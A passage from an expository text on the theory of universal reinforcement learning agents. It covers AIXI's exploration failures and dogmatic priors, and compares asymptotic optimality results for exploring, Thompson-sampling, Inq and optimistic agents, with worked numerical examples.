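Hutter also proved, without any condition on the class, that the Bayes-optimal policy is *Pareto optimal*. This means that no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. If such a policy existed, it would have a higher average value than $\pi_\xi$, since every model has positive weight, and that would contradict the definition of $\pi_\xi$.

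Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including the policy of always doing nothing. Suppose someone claims that a policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates $\pi$. The two must choose different actions after some history that both can produce. We can then build an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes and 0 forever if it isn't. In this environment $\pi$ earns more reward than $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ does not dominate $\pi$.

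Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". Each needs only a finite number of hidden states, so the problem also affects classes much smaller than AIXI's. Balanced Pareto optimality avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on the weights, and choosing them causes other problems.

### The agent that stops looking

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, as Lattimore and Hutter recount. The result applies to any fixed prior over these environments. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

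Leike gives a short proof using the environment $\mu$, where one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other starts a detour with no reward. A detour that starts at step $t$ lasts long enough to cover all but $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. Suppose the Bayesian agent takes the detour infinitely often.

1. At the start of a late detour, the agent's true value is at most $1/t$, which is close to zero.
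2. Along its own history, a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own value converges to the true value. Its mixture value at these moments must therefore also approach zero.
3. But $\mu$ is deterministic, so each correct prediction can only raise its posterior weight, which never falls below $w_\mu$. Taking the safe action forever is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, so the best mixture value is always at least $w_\mu/2$.

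The last two steps contradict each other, so the agent takes only finitely many detours. Changing the environment after the last detour, so that the neglected action gives a reward of 1 at every step, doesn't affect the agent's experience or behaviour. It keeps receiving 1/2 per step when it could receive 1. Because this gap persists at every late step, the agent fails even the weak standard. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

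*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a numerical example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing before an unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the model in which action 1 never gives a reward, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible $i$, starting from 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, trying action 1 at step 0 and switching to action 0 if it gives nothing has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

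Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will ever give a reward is now 1/103. One more trial is worth at most $\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$, which is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't improve these odds. The agent therefore never tries again, so it won't discover any reward that action 1 starts giving later. By the same arithmetic, a failed trial at step 10 would already end exploration.

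### A prior that enforces a dogma

Orseau's agent explores at first, but Leike and Hutter built a prior under which AIXI may never explore. Their construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and a small number $\varepsilon$. An environment $\nu$ behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior puts weight $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ on $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ on $\xi$.

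With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent is about 91 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. If it deviates, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so the deviation is worth at most 0.091. If it obeys, it expects to earn what $\pi$ earns under $\xi$. The agent therefore obeys for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from $\pi$. Obeying never weakens its belief in hell, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions for an obedient agent. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*.

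The new mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so the agent that uses it is a legitimate AIXI. It can get stuck on any lever with a positive expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can stay with a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would earn 1/2 per bit on average. Its intelligence score, when measured with a different prior, can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and under a suitable prior the policy of doing nothing gets a nearly maximal score.

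Such priors are hard to rule out. A prior over programs comes from a choice of universal computer, and requiring that this computer and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs doesn't help much. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, Leike and Hutter's computer needs only 4 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. Simulating theirs on the ordinary one takes a program about as long as the descriptions of the ordinary computer, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ combined, which is short if the dogma is simple. Leike and Hutter consider these computers unnatural but concede that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

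### Why the theorem still stands

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a bad prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal action. The two-lever class shows that this is compatible with Hutter's theorem. In that class, lever A gives a reward of 0.5, while lever B gives 0.4 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. One pull of B reveals which model is true.

Let $p$ be the prior weight of model 2. At $\gamma=0.9$, trying B loses 0.01 of value if model 1 is true and gains 0.4 if model 2 is true. The Bayesian agent tries it only if $0.4p>0.01(1-p)$, that is, if $p$ exceeds about 0.024. At $\gamma=0.99$, trying B loses only 0.001 if model 1 is true, and the threshold falls to about 0.0025. Waiting doesn't change the comparison, because the agent learns nothing from lever A. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ and $p=0.02$ therefore never tries B, and if model 2 is true, its gap stays at 0.4 forever.

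We can apply Hutter's inequality to this agent by comparing it with a policy that tries B immediately. That policy has a shortfall of 0.01 in model 1 and none in model 2, so its average shortfall is $0.98\times0.01=0.0098$. Dividing by model 2's weight of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.49, and the Bayesian agent's shortfall of 0.4 is within it. No policy is self-optimising for this class at $\gamma=0.9$, so the bound never shrinks to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

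With weights $1/k^2$, the guarantee applies and the agent meets it. The same agent, still with $p=0.02$, pulls lever A for 22 steps and tries B at step 23. By then, a single step carries so little of the remaining weight that trying B is worth the reward it may lose.

In ergodic MDPs, a growing horizon similarly protects the agent from dogmatic priors. The agent can leave any bad region, so a wrong move sets it back only for a bounded time, which eventually becomes negligible relative to the horizon. With a bounded horizon, the agent may fear a stretch of low reward that lasts longer than it looks ahead, which deters it as much as a permanent hell would. Leike concludes that the Bayes-optimal policy is then not asymptotically optimal even for ergodic MDPs. Leike and Hutter explain that "no threat of hell can deter" an agent that looks only one step ahead, so such an agent does succeed at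 predicting sequences.

The class of all computable environments admits no self-optimising policy, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI in its full generality. Leike's version does carry over. It allows another policy to produce the history, and if that policy explores thoroughly, the Bayes-optimal policy will act near-optimally on the resulting history. In the two-lever class, a single pull of B by the other policy is enough, whatever the value of $p$. A Bayesian agent draws the right conclusions from evidence but may not explore enough to collect that evidence itself.

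### Is it wrong to stop?

Orseau's 2013 paper describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal in a certain sense but still the most rational one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* calls it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that more exploration is not worth the risk, given what happens to asymptotically optimal agents. It gives the example of a child who wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thinks it unlikely and is right not to test it, though he may be missing something wonderful.

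This is a good reply to the demand for asymptotic optimality but a weaker defence of AIXI, because the agent's caution depends on its prior, which need not reflect the actual danger. In the two-lever class nothing dangerous can happen, yet the agent with $p=0.02$ gives up 0.4 of value forever to avoid a risk of 0.01. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent keeps following its policy $\pi$ because it expects any deviation to lead to a trap, even if $\pi$ is reckless and leads it into real traps. The reply works if the prior is good, but the theory doesn't specify which priors are good.

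Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting before it has learned much, so its initial biases persist. They think adding a separate exploration component partly solves this, as Tor Lattimore did in 2013 with his agent BayesExp.

### Learning to act without planning

AIXI plans by searching through every possible future. Two later agents are designed to keep its guarantees without the search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which has a Bayes mixture $\zeta$ over policies as well as the mixture $\xi$ over environments. It uses $\zeta$ to predict its own future actions and picks the current action that would be best if those predictions were correct. That action becomes part of the history, $\zeta$ updates on it, and the predicted behaviour improves a little. In small experiments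 with computable approximations, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in the other two.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's mixture value converges in expectation to AIXI's, provided that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that after a single unusual action, the agent's expected shortfall can exceed that on its normal path only by a factor below $1/\gamma$, or about 1.11 at $\gamma=0.9$. They conjecture that this condition holds outside exotic classes.

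Their self-optimising theorem also assumes that the predicted policy $\zeta$ has at least as high a mixture value as the rival plans, up to a vanishing error. In Hutter's proof, the corresponding step is true by definition, because $\pi_\xi$ maximises mixture value. The new theorem depends heavily on this assumption, and Catt and colleagues say they have not found an interesting class that satisfies it together with the theorem's other conditions. They add that under geometric discounting there may be no widely recognised class with self-optimising policies, which would limit the original theorem just as much.

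AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, does without an environment model too. For each available action, it predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded to one of $M$ levels, directly from its history. It acts at random with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. It has to wait $H$ steps to observe the total for an action, so it adds these totals to its record only every $N$ steps.

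For any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings ensure that, with probability 1, AIQI's value gap eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, one choice that meets the theorem's conditions is $H=66$, $M=1000$, $N=104$ and a random action on one step in a thousand. The theorem assumes that the agent's class of predictors contains the true distribution of its own returns. This assumption is delicate because the returns depend on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on the predictors. The usual solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

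In the long run, AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best mixture value along its own histories, so it is nearly Bayes-optimal on them. AIXI is exactly Bayes-optimal but can still miss the true optimum by 1/2. AIQI avoids this because its random actions keep producing evidence about the alternatives, and on such histories the best policy for the mixture and the best policy for the true environment end up with nearly the same value.

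AIQI loses the self-optimising property. If it takes over from another policy, the returns in its record depend on the later actions that policy chose, so AIQI picks the action that would be best if the old policy were to choose all the actions after it. The paper constructs classes in which a self-optimising policy exists, and AIXI is therefore self-optimising, but AIQI stays more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum.

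## The exploring answer: never stop testing

A Bayesian agent stops exploring once it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain. An exploring agent acts on its best guess most of the time but keeps testing alternatives forever, at a rate that shrinks towards zero. Its tests must be frequent and long enough to expose any wrong guess, yet rare enough that the reward lost to them shrinks to zero. Lattimore and Hutter found to their surprise that whether an agent can meet both requirements depends on how far ahead it looks.

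### What deterministic agents cannot do

Their model class contains every deterministic environment that a program can compute. Their policies are deterministic too, so the same history always leads to the same action. In this setting they prove three limits:

- Under a computable discount, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
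- Under the weights $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether computable or not.

The proof for strong optimality uses two actions, "up" and "down". In environment $\mu$, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. A run of downs is a *long trial* if it covers at least a quarter of the remaining discount weight. When an agent starts a long trial in $\mu$, its value is at most 3/8, while the optimal value is 1/2. If long trials recurred forever, the gap between these values would not converge to zero, so a strongly optimal policy must start no long trials from some step $T$ on.

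Another environment, $\nu$, matches $\mu$ until step $T$. After that, down still gives 0 at first, but once the agent completes a long trial, every further down gives a reward of 1. The agent never completes a long trial, so it sees exactly what it would see in $\mu$ and never gets more than 1/2. Always choosing down would be worth at least 3/4, so the agent's gap is at least 1/4 forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a long trial takes three steps and the third down already gives 1, so always choosing down is worth 0.81.

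The proof requires $\nu$ to belong to the model class. A program for $\nu$ needs the number $T$ and the length of a long trial at each step, and it can calculate that length if the discount is computable. The program does not need to contain the agent's policy, so the theorem also covers uncomputable agents such as AIXI. Since the gap is at least 1/4, *A Model-Free Universal AI* states the theorem as ruling out asymptotic ε-optimality, which allows a permanent shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$, for deterministic policies whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

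The limit on computable policies has a shorter proof. An environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program picks. The agent then gets 0 at every step, although 1 is always available. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, a simple modification shows that computable policies that randomise cannot be strongly optimal. For instance, the environment could reward the action the policy is least likely to take. With two actions, the agent would then get at most about 1/2 per step.

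Lattimore and Hutter do not consider this fatal, because such an environment is roughly as complex as the policy that fails in it and the world is not usually adversarial. They concede that an environment containing other learning agents could lead to an arms race in complexity. Leike later gave a weakly optimal agent that is *limit computable*, meaning a program can approximate its choices ever more closely, but with no way to tell when it has reached them.

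The last limit concerns agents that look very far ahead. Under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps, so a trial that covers a fixed share of the weight must last about as long as the agent has already lived. If down gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, each trial from step $t$ to step $2t$ pulls the running average of the agent's value at least 1/64 below the optimum. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such trials. If the environment unlocks a reward of 1 after a trial later than the policy's last, the policy never reaches it and a gap of at least 1/8 remains forever. Leike reports that Lattimore generalised this result to every discount whose effective horizon does not grow more slowly than the agent's age.

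### Bursts of random action

Under geometric discounting, a trial of fixed length takes up a vanishing share of the agent's life, which makes weak optimality possible. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that puts all the models in a fixed order and follows the optimal policy for the first one consistent with its history. At each step $n$, it also starts exploring with probability $1/n$, choosing its actions by coin toss for about $\log n$ steps. They prove that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in all deterministic computable environments.

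The agent moves down its list only when experience contradicts its current model. It never moves past the true environment $\mu$, so it eventually settles on some model $\nu$ for good. Suppose the optimal policy for $\nu$ falls short in $\mu$ on average. Then at many steps, following $\mu$'s optimal policy for one effective horizon would contradict $\nu$, and infinitely many bursts begin at such steps. With two actions and a horizon of $h$ steps, a long enough burst matches that policy with probability $2^{-h}$. Under geometric discounting $h$ stays fixed, so with infinitely many attempts the agent is certain to match it at some point. The agent would then drop $\nu$, which is impossible because it has settled on $\nu$ for good. The optimal policy for $\nu$ must therefore be good enough in $\mu$.

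On average, the agent starts about 14 of these bursts in its first million steps and spends only about 100 of those steps acting at random.

Isolated random actions would not be enough. If the agent took a single random action with probability $1/n$ at step $n$, the probability of two in a row would be about $1/n^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent would almost surely make only finitely many two-step trials. It would then miss any reward that a later two-step trial unlocks.

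The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the argument behind it allows extreme delays. At $\gamma = 0.9$, correcting a gap of 0.1 may require 22 correct actions in a row, and only about one random burst in four million produces them. Since the agent starts only about $\ln n$ bursts in its first $n$ steps, four million bursts would take about $e^{4{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

The rule for choosing a model also depends on the environment being deterministic. If a model allows for chance, bad luck makes it less plausible but may never contradict it, so the agent can stay with a wrong model. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran agents from this theory in small grid worlds and found that the one using the first consistent model failed in a stochastic class.

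### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses the posterior to handle randomness in the environment. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing between levers with unknown rewards. In the general version by Leike and colleagues, the agent draws a model from the posterior, follows that model's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The horizon covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight, and $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero over time.

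In the two-lever class at $\gamma = 0.9$, a Bayesian agent that gives model 2 a weight of 0.02 never tries lever B. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs picks model 2 in one draw out of fifty and then pulls B. If each draw lasts 44 steps, it first tries B after about 2,200 steps on average. For the same reason, a dogmatic prior does not stop a Thompson sampler from exploring. A sampler that is 91 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell still makes 9 per cent of its draws from other models, and in some of these the best policy is to disobey.

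Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, and under any discount. Leike explains the idea by sorting the models into three groups. If the drawn model's optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, the agent does well. If the model predicts too much reward, the agent earns less than predicted and lowers the model's weight. A model that predicts too little reward may keep its weight while the agent follows it, but it loses weight when the agent draws a better model and earns more than the first one predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw good models.

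This argument works for deterministic environments, but in stochastic ones a disappointing result may just be bad luck. The full proof therefore compares predictions. Any model that keeps a substantial weight has a substantial chance of being the next draw. If it disagreed strongly with the true environment $\mu$ about the outcome of its own optimal policy or of $\mu$'s, the agent would keep finding evidence of the disagreement. For a late draw $\rho$, the two environments therefore almost agree on the value of both policies, with high probability. If they differ by at most $\beta$, then

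$$V_\mu^* \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}+\beta \;\le\; V_\rho^*+\beta \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}+2\beta .$$

The policy that the agent follows is thus within $2\beta$ of the optimum in $\mu$, and $\beta$ can be as small as we like.

Under the conditions on recoverability and discounting given earlier, Thompson sampling's regret therefore grows more slowly than the number of steps. To get from optimality in mean to small regret, Leike and colleagues translate discounted losses into undiscounted ones. Suppose that from step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted shortfall against any rival stays below $\varepsilon$. Its regret after $m$ steps is then at most

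$$\varepsilon(m+1)+(1-\varepsilon)\,t_0+H_m(\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at step $m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t_0 = 10{,}000$ and the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the bound after a million steps is about 29,000, or 0.03 per step. But the theorem does not say how large $t_0$ is.

In practice, following one random guess for a whole horizon can waste a lot of time. Aslanides placed a Thompson sampler in a ten-by-ten grid with a single reward dispenser. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps, and it made much slower initial progress than an approximation of the Bayesian agent. It still clearly outperformed Q-learning (a standard method that learns the values of actions directly) with random exploration.

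Thompson sampling is also useful in game theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats the other players in an unknown game as part of each player's environment. If every player's strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean for a class that contains these environments, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1.

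### Exploring where there is more to learn

Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores in phases, during which it maximises the information it expects to gain. This aims directly at learning, unlike coin tosses or Thompson sampling. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, introduces Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), an agent that applies the same idea without committing to whole phases.

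Inq measures what it learns by how far its posterior moves. If its history grows from $h$ to $h'$, the *information gain* is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu(h')\,\log\frac{w_\nu(h')}{w_\nu(h)}.$$

In the first lever example, the right lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 under model A and 0.2 under model B, and model A had a weight of 1/4. The expected information gain from one pull of that lever is about 0.15, using natural logarithms. The left lever has a known reward, so pulling it gives no information.

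For every length $m$, Inq finds the *expedition* of $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. At each step it may begin a new expedition or continue one that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given $m$-step expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot\text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. Otherwise Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

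Because Inq draws again at every step, it rarely completes long expeditions. The probability that its draws select all three steps of a given three-step expedition is at most $(1/36)^3$, or about 1 in 47,000. But if an agent had to finish each expedition, its value would drop sharply every time it started one.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded. The proof has three steps:

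1. The prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero.
2. If some $m$-step plan stayed informative, the probability of the best $m$-step expedition would not go to zero. So no plan stays informative, and Inq's predictions become accurate for every plan of $m$ steps, including plans it doesn't follow.
3. With a bounded horizon, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all the weight. The Bayes-optimal policy is then close to the true optimum, and Inq follows it almost all the time.

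AIXI lacks the second step and can remain uncertain forever about plans it never tries. A fixed timetable for exploring can't easily replace this step. If a chance to unlock a reward comes up only at time steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent that explores less merely because it is older may miss every one. Inq's probability of exploring instead depends on how much it still has to learn.

In experiments on ten-by-ten grids, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On twenty-by-twenty grids, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so when a Thompson sampler drew a model that placed the dispenser farther away than that, it moved at random instead of heading for new cells.

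### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

Lattimore and Hutter state in their abstract that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but they define policies as deterministic, so their theorem doesn't apply to agents that randomise. Leike and colleagues still listed the question for randomised policies as open in 2016. Inq, which randomises, was later shown to be strongly asymptotically optimal.

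The up-and-down environments show how randomising helps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the hidden reward unlocks after three downs in a row. Suppose that until then, the agent independently chooses down at each step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$. Three downs in a row then have a probability of about $1/t$. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent keeps making three-step trials and will unlock the reward if there is one. If there is none, its gap at step $t$ is at most half of $t^{-1/3}$, which is 0.005 at step one million. The gap stays small even after two downs in a row, because a third is still unlikely. This agent neither gives up long trials nor has large gaps forever, although the proof assumed that every agent must do one or the other.

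This simple schedule fails if the reward requires four downs in a row, because $t^{-4/3}$ has a finite sum. Inq's rule works however many downs in a row the reward requires.

The escape comes partly from how the theory counts losses. Suppose someone drew all the agent's random numbers in advance and wrote them into its policy. The agent would take the same actions, but the policy would be deterministic. The gap would be at least 0.05 whenever the agent was about to choose down in $\mu$, which would happen infinitely often. The randomised policy has a smaller gap at the same step only because the theory measures value before the draw, as with the random tests of lever B.

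The impossibility theorem also covers geometric discounting, where the horizon is bounded, so the bounded horizon does not remove the contradiction. Inq's proof still relies on the bound, because it shows that predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps, while an agent with a growing horizon needs accuracy over ever longer stretches. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof.

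| Agent | Model class | Condition on the discount | Asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | Deterministic computable environments | Geometric | Weak |
| BayesExp | Any countable class | Horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the agent's age | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | None | In mean |
| Inq | Any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | Bounded horizon | Strong |

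### How much exploration is enough

Information is not always useful. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of three levers with noisy rewards that average 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Pulling any lever is equally informative, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third, although it is soon obvious that this lever is the worst.

His alternative measures uncertainty in units of reward. Let $\hat V^\pi$ be the agent's current estimate of the value of policy $\pi$, for example its value in the Bayes mixture. The *exploration potential* after history $h$ is

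$$\mathrm{EP}(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\big|V_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}(h)-\hat V^{\pi_\nu^*}(h)\big|.$$

For each model, exploration potential takes the difference between the value of the model's best policy in that model and the agent's estimate for the same policy. It multiplies each difference by the model's weight and adds the results. In the class with levers A and B, let model 2 have a weight of 0.02. Always pulling A is worth 0.5 both in model 1 and in the agent's estimate, so model 1 adds nothing. Always pulling B is worth 0.9 in model 2, but the agent's estimate is 0.41. The exploration potential is therefore $0.02 \times 0.49 = 0.0098$. It stays there as long as the agent pulls only A, and falls to zero after one pull of B.

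Leike proves that the policy that looks best to the agent falls short of the optimal value by at most $\mathrm{EP}(h)/w_\mu(h)$ plus the agent's error in estimating that policy's value. An agent can therefore become optimal by exploring until its exploration potential $\mathrm{EP}(h)$ approaches zero, while gradually switching to the policy that looks best. Conversely, if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, its exploration potential must go to zero, provided that each environment has a *strongly unique* optimal policy. This condition rules out very different policies whose values also approach the optimum.

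An agent can also always choose the action it expects to reduce exploration potential the most. In a test with four levers that paid off with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, this rule overtook UCB1, a standard optimistic method, after 10,000 steps, but it did not beat Thompson sampling. Leike warns that the rule is generally a poor way to collect reward in more complex environments such as MDPs.

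## The optimistic answer, and the cases where it fails

Unlike an exploring agent, an optimistic agent needs no rule for when to run tests, because it always acts on the model that predicts the most reward among those consistent with its experience. If that model is wrong, either its predictions fail and the agent discards it, or the agent still receives the predicted reward. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proved that such an agent is asymptotically optimal in any finite class of deterministic environments, without assuming ergodicity or that the agent can recover from mistakes.

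### The agent and the proof

For deterministic environments, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Among all policies and all models consistent with the history, find the pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ with the highest value.
2. Follow $\pi^*$ until an observation or reward contradicts $\nu^*$.
3. Discard every model that the history contradicts, and return to step 1.

In the two-lever class, lever A again pays 0.5, and lever B pays 0.4 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2. The best value is 0.5 in model 1 and 0.9 in model 2, so the optimist acts on model 2 and pulls B. If B pays 0.9, the optimist stays with B, and if B pays 0.4, it discards model 2 and pulls A from then on. A Bayesian agent that gives model 2 a weight of 0.02 never tries B at $\gamma=0.9$. The optimist has no prior weights that could stop it from trying B.

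The theorem states that if the class contains the true environment $\mu$, the agent's value gap is exactly zero from some step $T$ onward. Each refutation removes at least one model for good. The class is finite, so there is a last refutation, and $T$ is the step after it. From then on the agent keeps the same pair $(\pi^*,\nu^*)$ and everything it sees agrees with $\nu^*$, so it earns exactly what $\nu^*$ predicts. No policy has a higher value in any remaining model, and $\mu$ is one of those models because the history can't contradict it. The optimal value in $\mu$ is therefore no higher than the value the agent achieves:

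$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) \;\le\; V_{\nu^*}^{\pi^*}(h_{<t}) = V_\mu^{\pi^*}(h_{<t}).$$

The inequality needs an argument because the agent may have chosen its pair long before step $t$. Suppose that at step $t$ some policy $\tilde\pi$ had a higher value in a remaining model $\tilde\nu$. Both models agree with the rewards so far. At the time of the choice, the plan "follow $\pi^*$ until $t$, then $\tilde\pi$" would therefore have had a higher value in $\tilde\nu$ than $\pi^*$ had in $\nu^*$, and the agent would have picked it instead. Sunehag and Hutter state this for geometric discounting, but the argument works for any weights $\gamma_k$ fixed in advance, because the agent's ranking of future rewards doesn't change over time.

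The agent may never find out which model is true. Its final model can be wrong about actions it never takes, but these errors don't make it perform worse. If one of those actions led to something better in $\mu$, $\mu$ would have had the higher best value and the agent would have acted on $\mu$.

A gap of exactly zero is more than strong asymptotic optimality requires. The agent is still not self-optimising, because no policy is self-optimising in the two-lever class at $\gamma=0.9$.

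### Counting the bad steps

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent's value falls short by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They define values as unscaled discounted sums, which run from 0 to 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, so a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to 0.01 on the scale used so far.

If $\nu^*$ survives the next $\ell$ steps, the agent collects the predicted rewards for those steps. All later rewards together are worth at most $\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$, which equals $\varepsilon$ when $\ell=\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))/\log\gamma$. So the agent can be more than $\varepsilon$ short only during the $\ell$ steps before a refutation. Since $\log\gamma\le\gamma-1$, the number of bad steps is at most

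$$|\mathcal{M}|\cdot\frac{\log(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))}{\gamma-1}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models. With 10 models, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives about 460 steps. In their 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter count only the nine models that can turn out false, which lowers the figure to about 414.

The bound does not restrict when the bad steps occur. If lever B improves at step one million in some model, the optimist will wait until about then to test B.

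The bound also grows in proportion to the number of models, and in general no agent can avoid this. If only one of ten levers gives a reward, and there is one model for each possibility, any agent may have to try nine levers to find out which one it is. But models often share parts. Sunehag and Hutter call a rule that predicts some features of the next observation a *law*, and build models by combining laws. If an observation consists of ten constant binary features, there are 1,024 possible models but only 20 laws, one for each value of each feature. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent eliminates that law and every model that contains it. Any complete model needs ten laws, so at most ten of the 20 can fail, and the bound drops from about 47,000 bad steps to 460.

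### When outcomes depend on chance

A stochastic model may fit the history badly without contradicting it. The stochastic version of the agent therefore drops a model once the probability that model assigns to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability assigned by any model. The agent also chooses its model again at every step, because new evidence can lower a model's best value without eliminating the model.

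In the first lever example, the left lever always pays 0.5, and the right lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 under model A and 0.2 under model B. The optimist starts with the right lever. Each success multiplies the probability of the history under A, relative to B, by 4, and each failure divides it by 4. With $z=0.001$, the agent drops A as soon as failures outnumber successes by five, since $1/4^5=1/1{,}024$ is below $z$. If B is true, this takes about eight pulls on average, and the agent then switches to the left lever for good. If A is true, failures still lead by five at some point with probability $(0.2/0.8)^5=1/1{,}024$. The agent then drops the true model and earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than the best policy forever.

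Sunehag and Hutter prove that, with probability at least $1-z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, the gap eventually stays below any given $\varepsilon>0$. This bound is nearly exact in the example, where the theorem allows a failure probability of 0.001 and the true one is 1/1,024. The proof first shows that the true model probably survives. By the same reasoning as in the self-optimising theorem, the probability that a given false model ever makes the history $1/z$ times as probable as the truth does is at most $z$. If other models also survive, their predictions about what the agent will see must eventually match the truth. Their predictions for the agent's own policy are then almost correct, and the highest of these predictions is at least the true optimum.

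The stochastic optimist falls just short of strong asymptotic optimality because its probability of success is below 1. A smaller $z$ makes failure less likely, but the agent then takes longer to rule out false models. The 2012 paper extends the result to some infinite classes that finitely many models can approximate to any desired accuracy, such as all MDPs with a given number of states.

### Is optimism rational?

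Sunehag and Hutter use bets to argue that acting on the best case, though it looks like wishful thinking, is rational in a slightly weakened sense.

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) first sets out the strict version. A bet assigns a gain or loss to each possible outcome, and the agent must accept or reject every bet. It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite side. It also accepts any sum or positive multiple of bets it accepts, and it never turns down a sure profit. These axioms imply a single set of probabilities for the outcomes, under which the agent accepts bets with a positive expected gain and rejects those with a negative one. An agent that follows the axioms over a sequence of decisions is Bayesian.

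The 2015 article relaxes the symmetry between the two sides of a bet. An agent that rejects one side must still accept the other, but it may now accept both. The remaining axioms apply to rejection, so the agent rejects sure losses and any sum of bets that it rejects individually. Such an agent has several sets of probabilities and accepts a bet if *any* of them gives the bet a positive expected gain.

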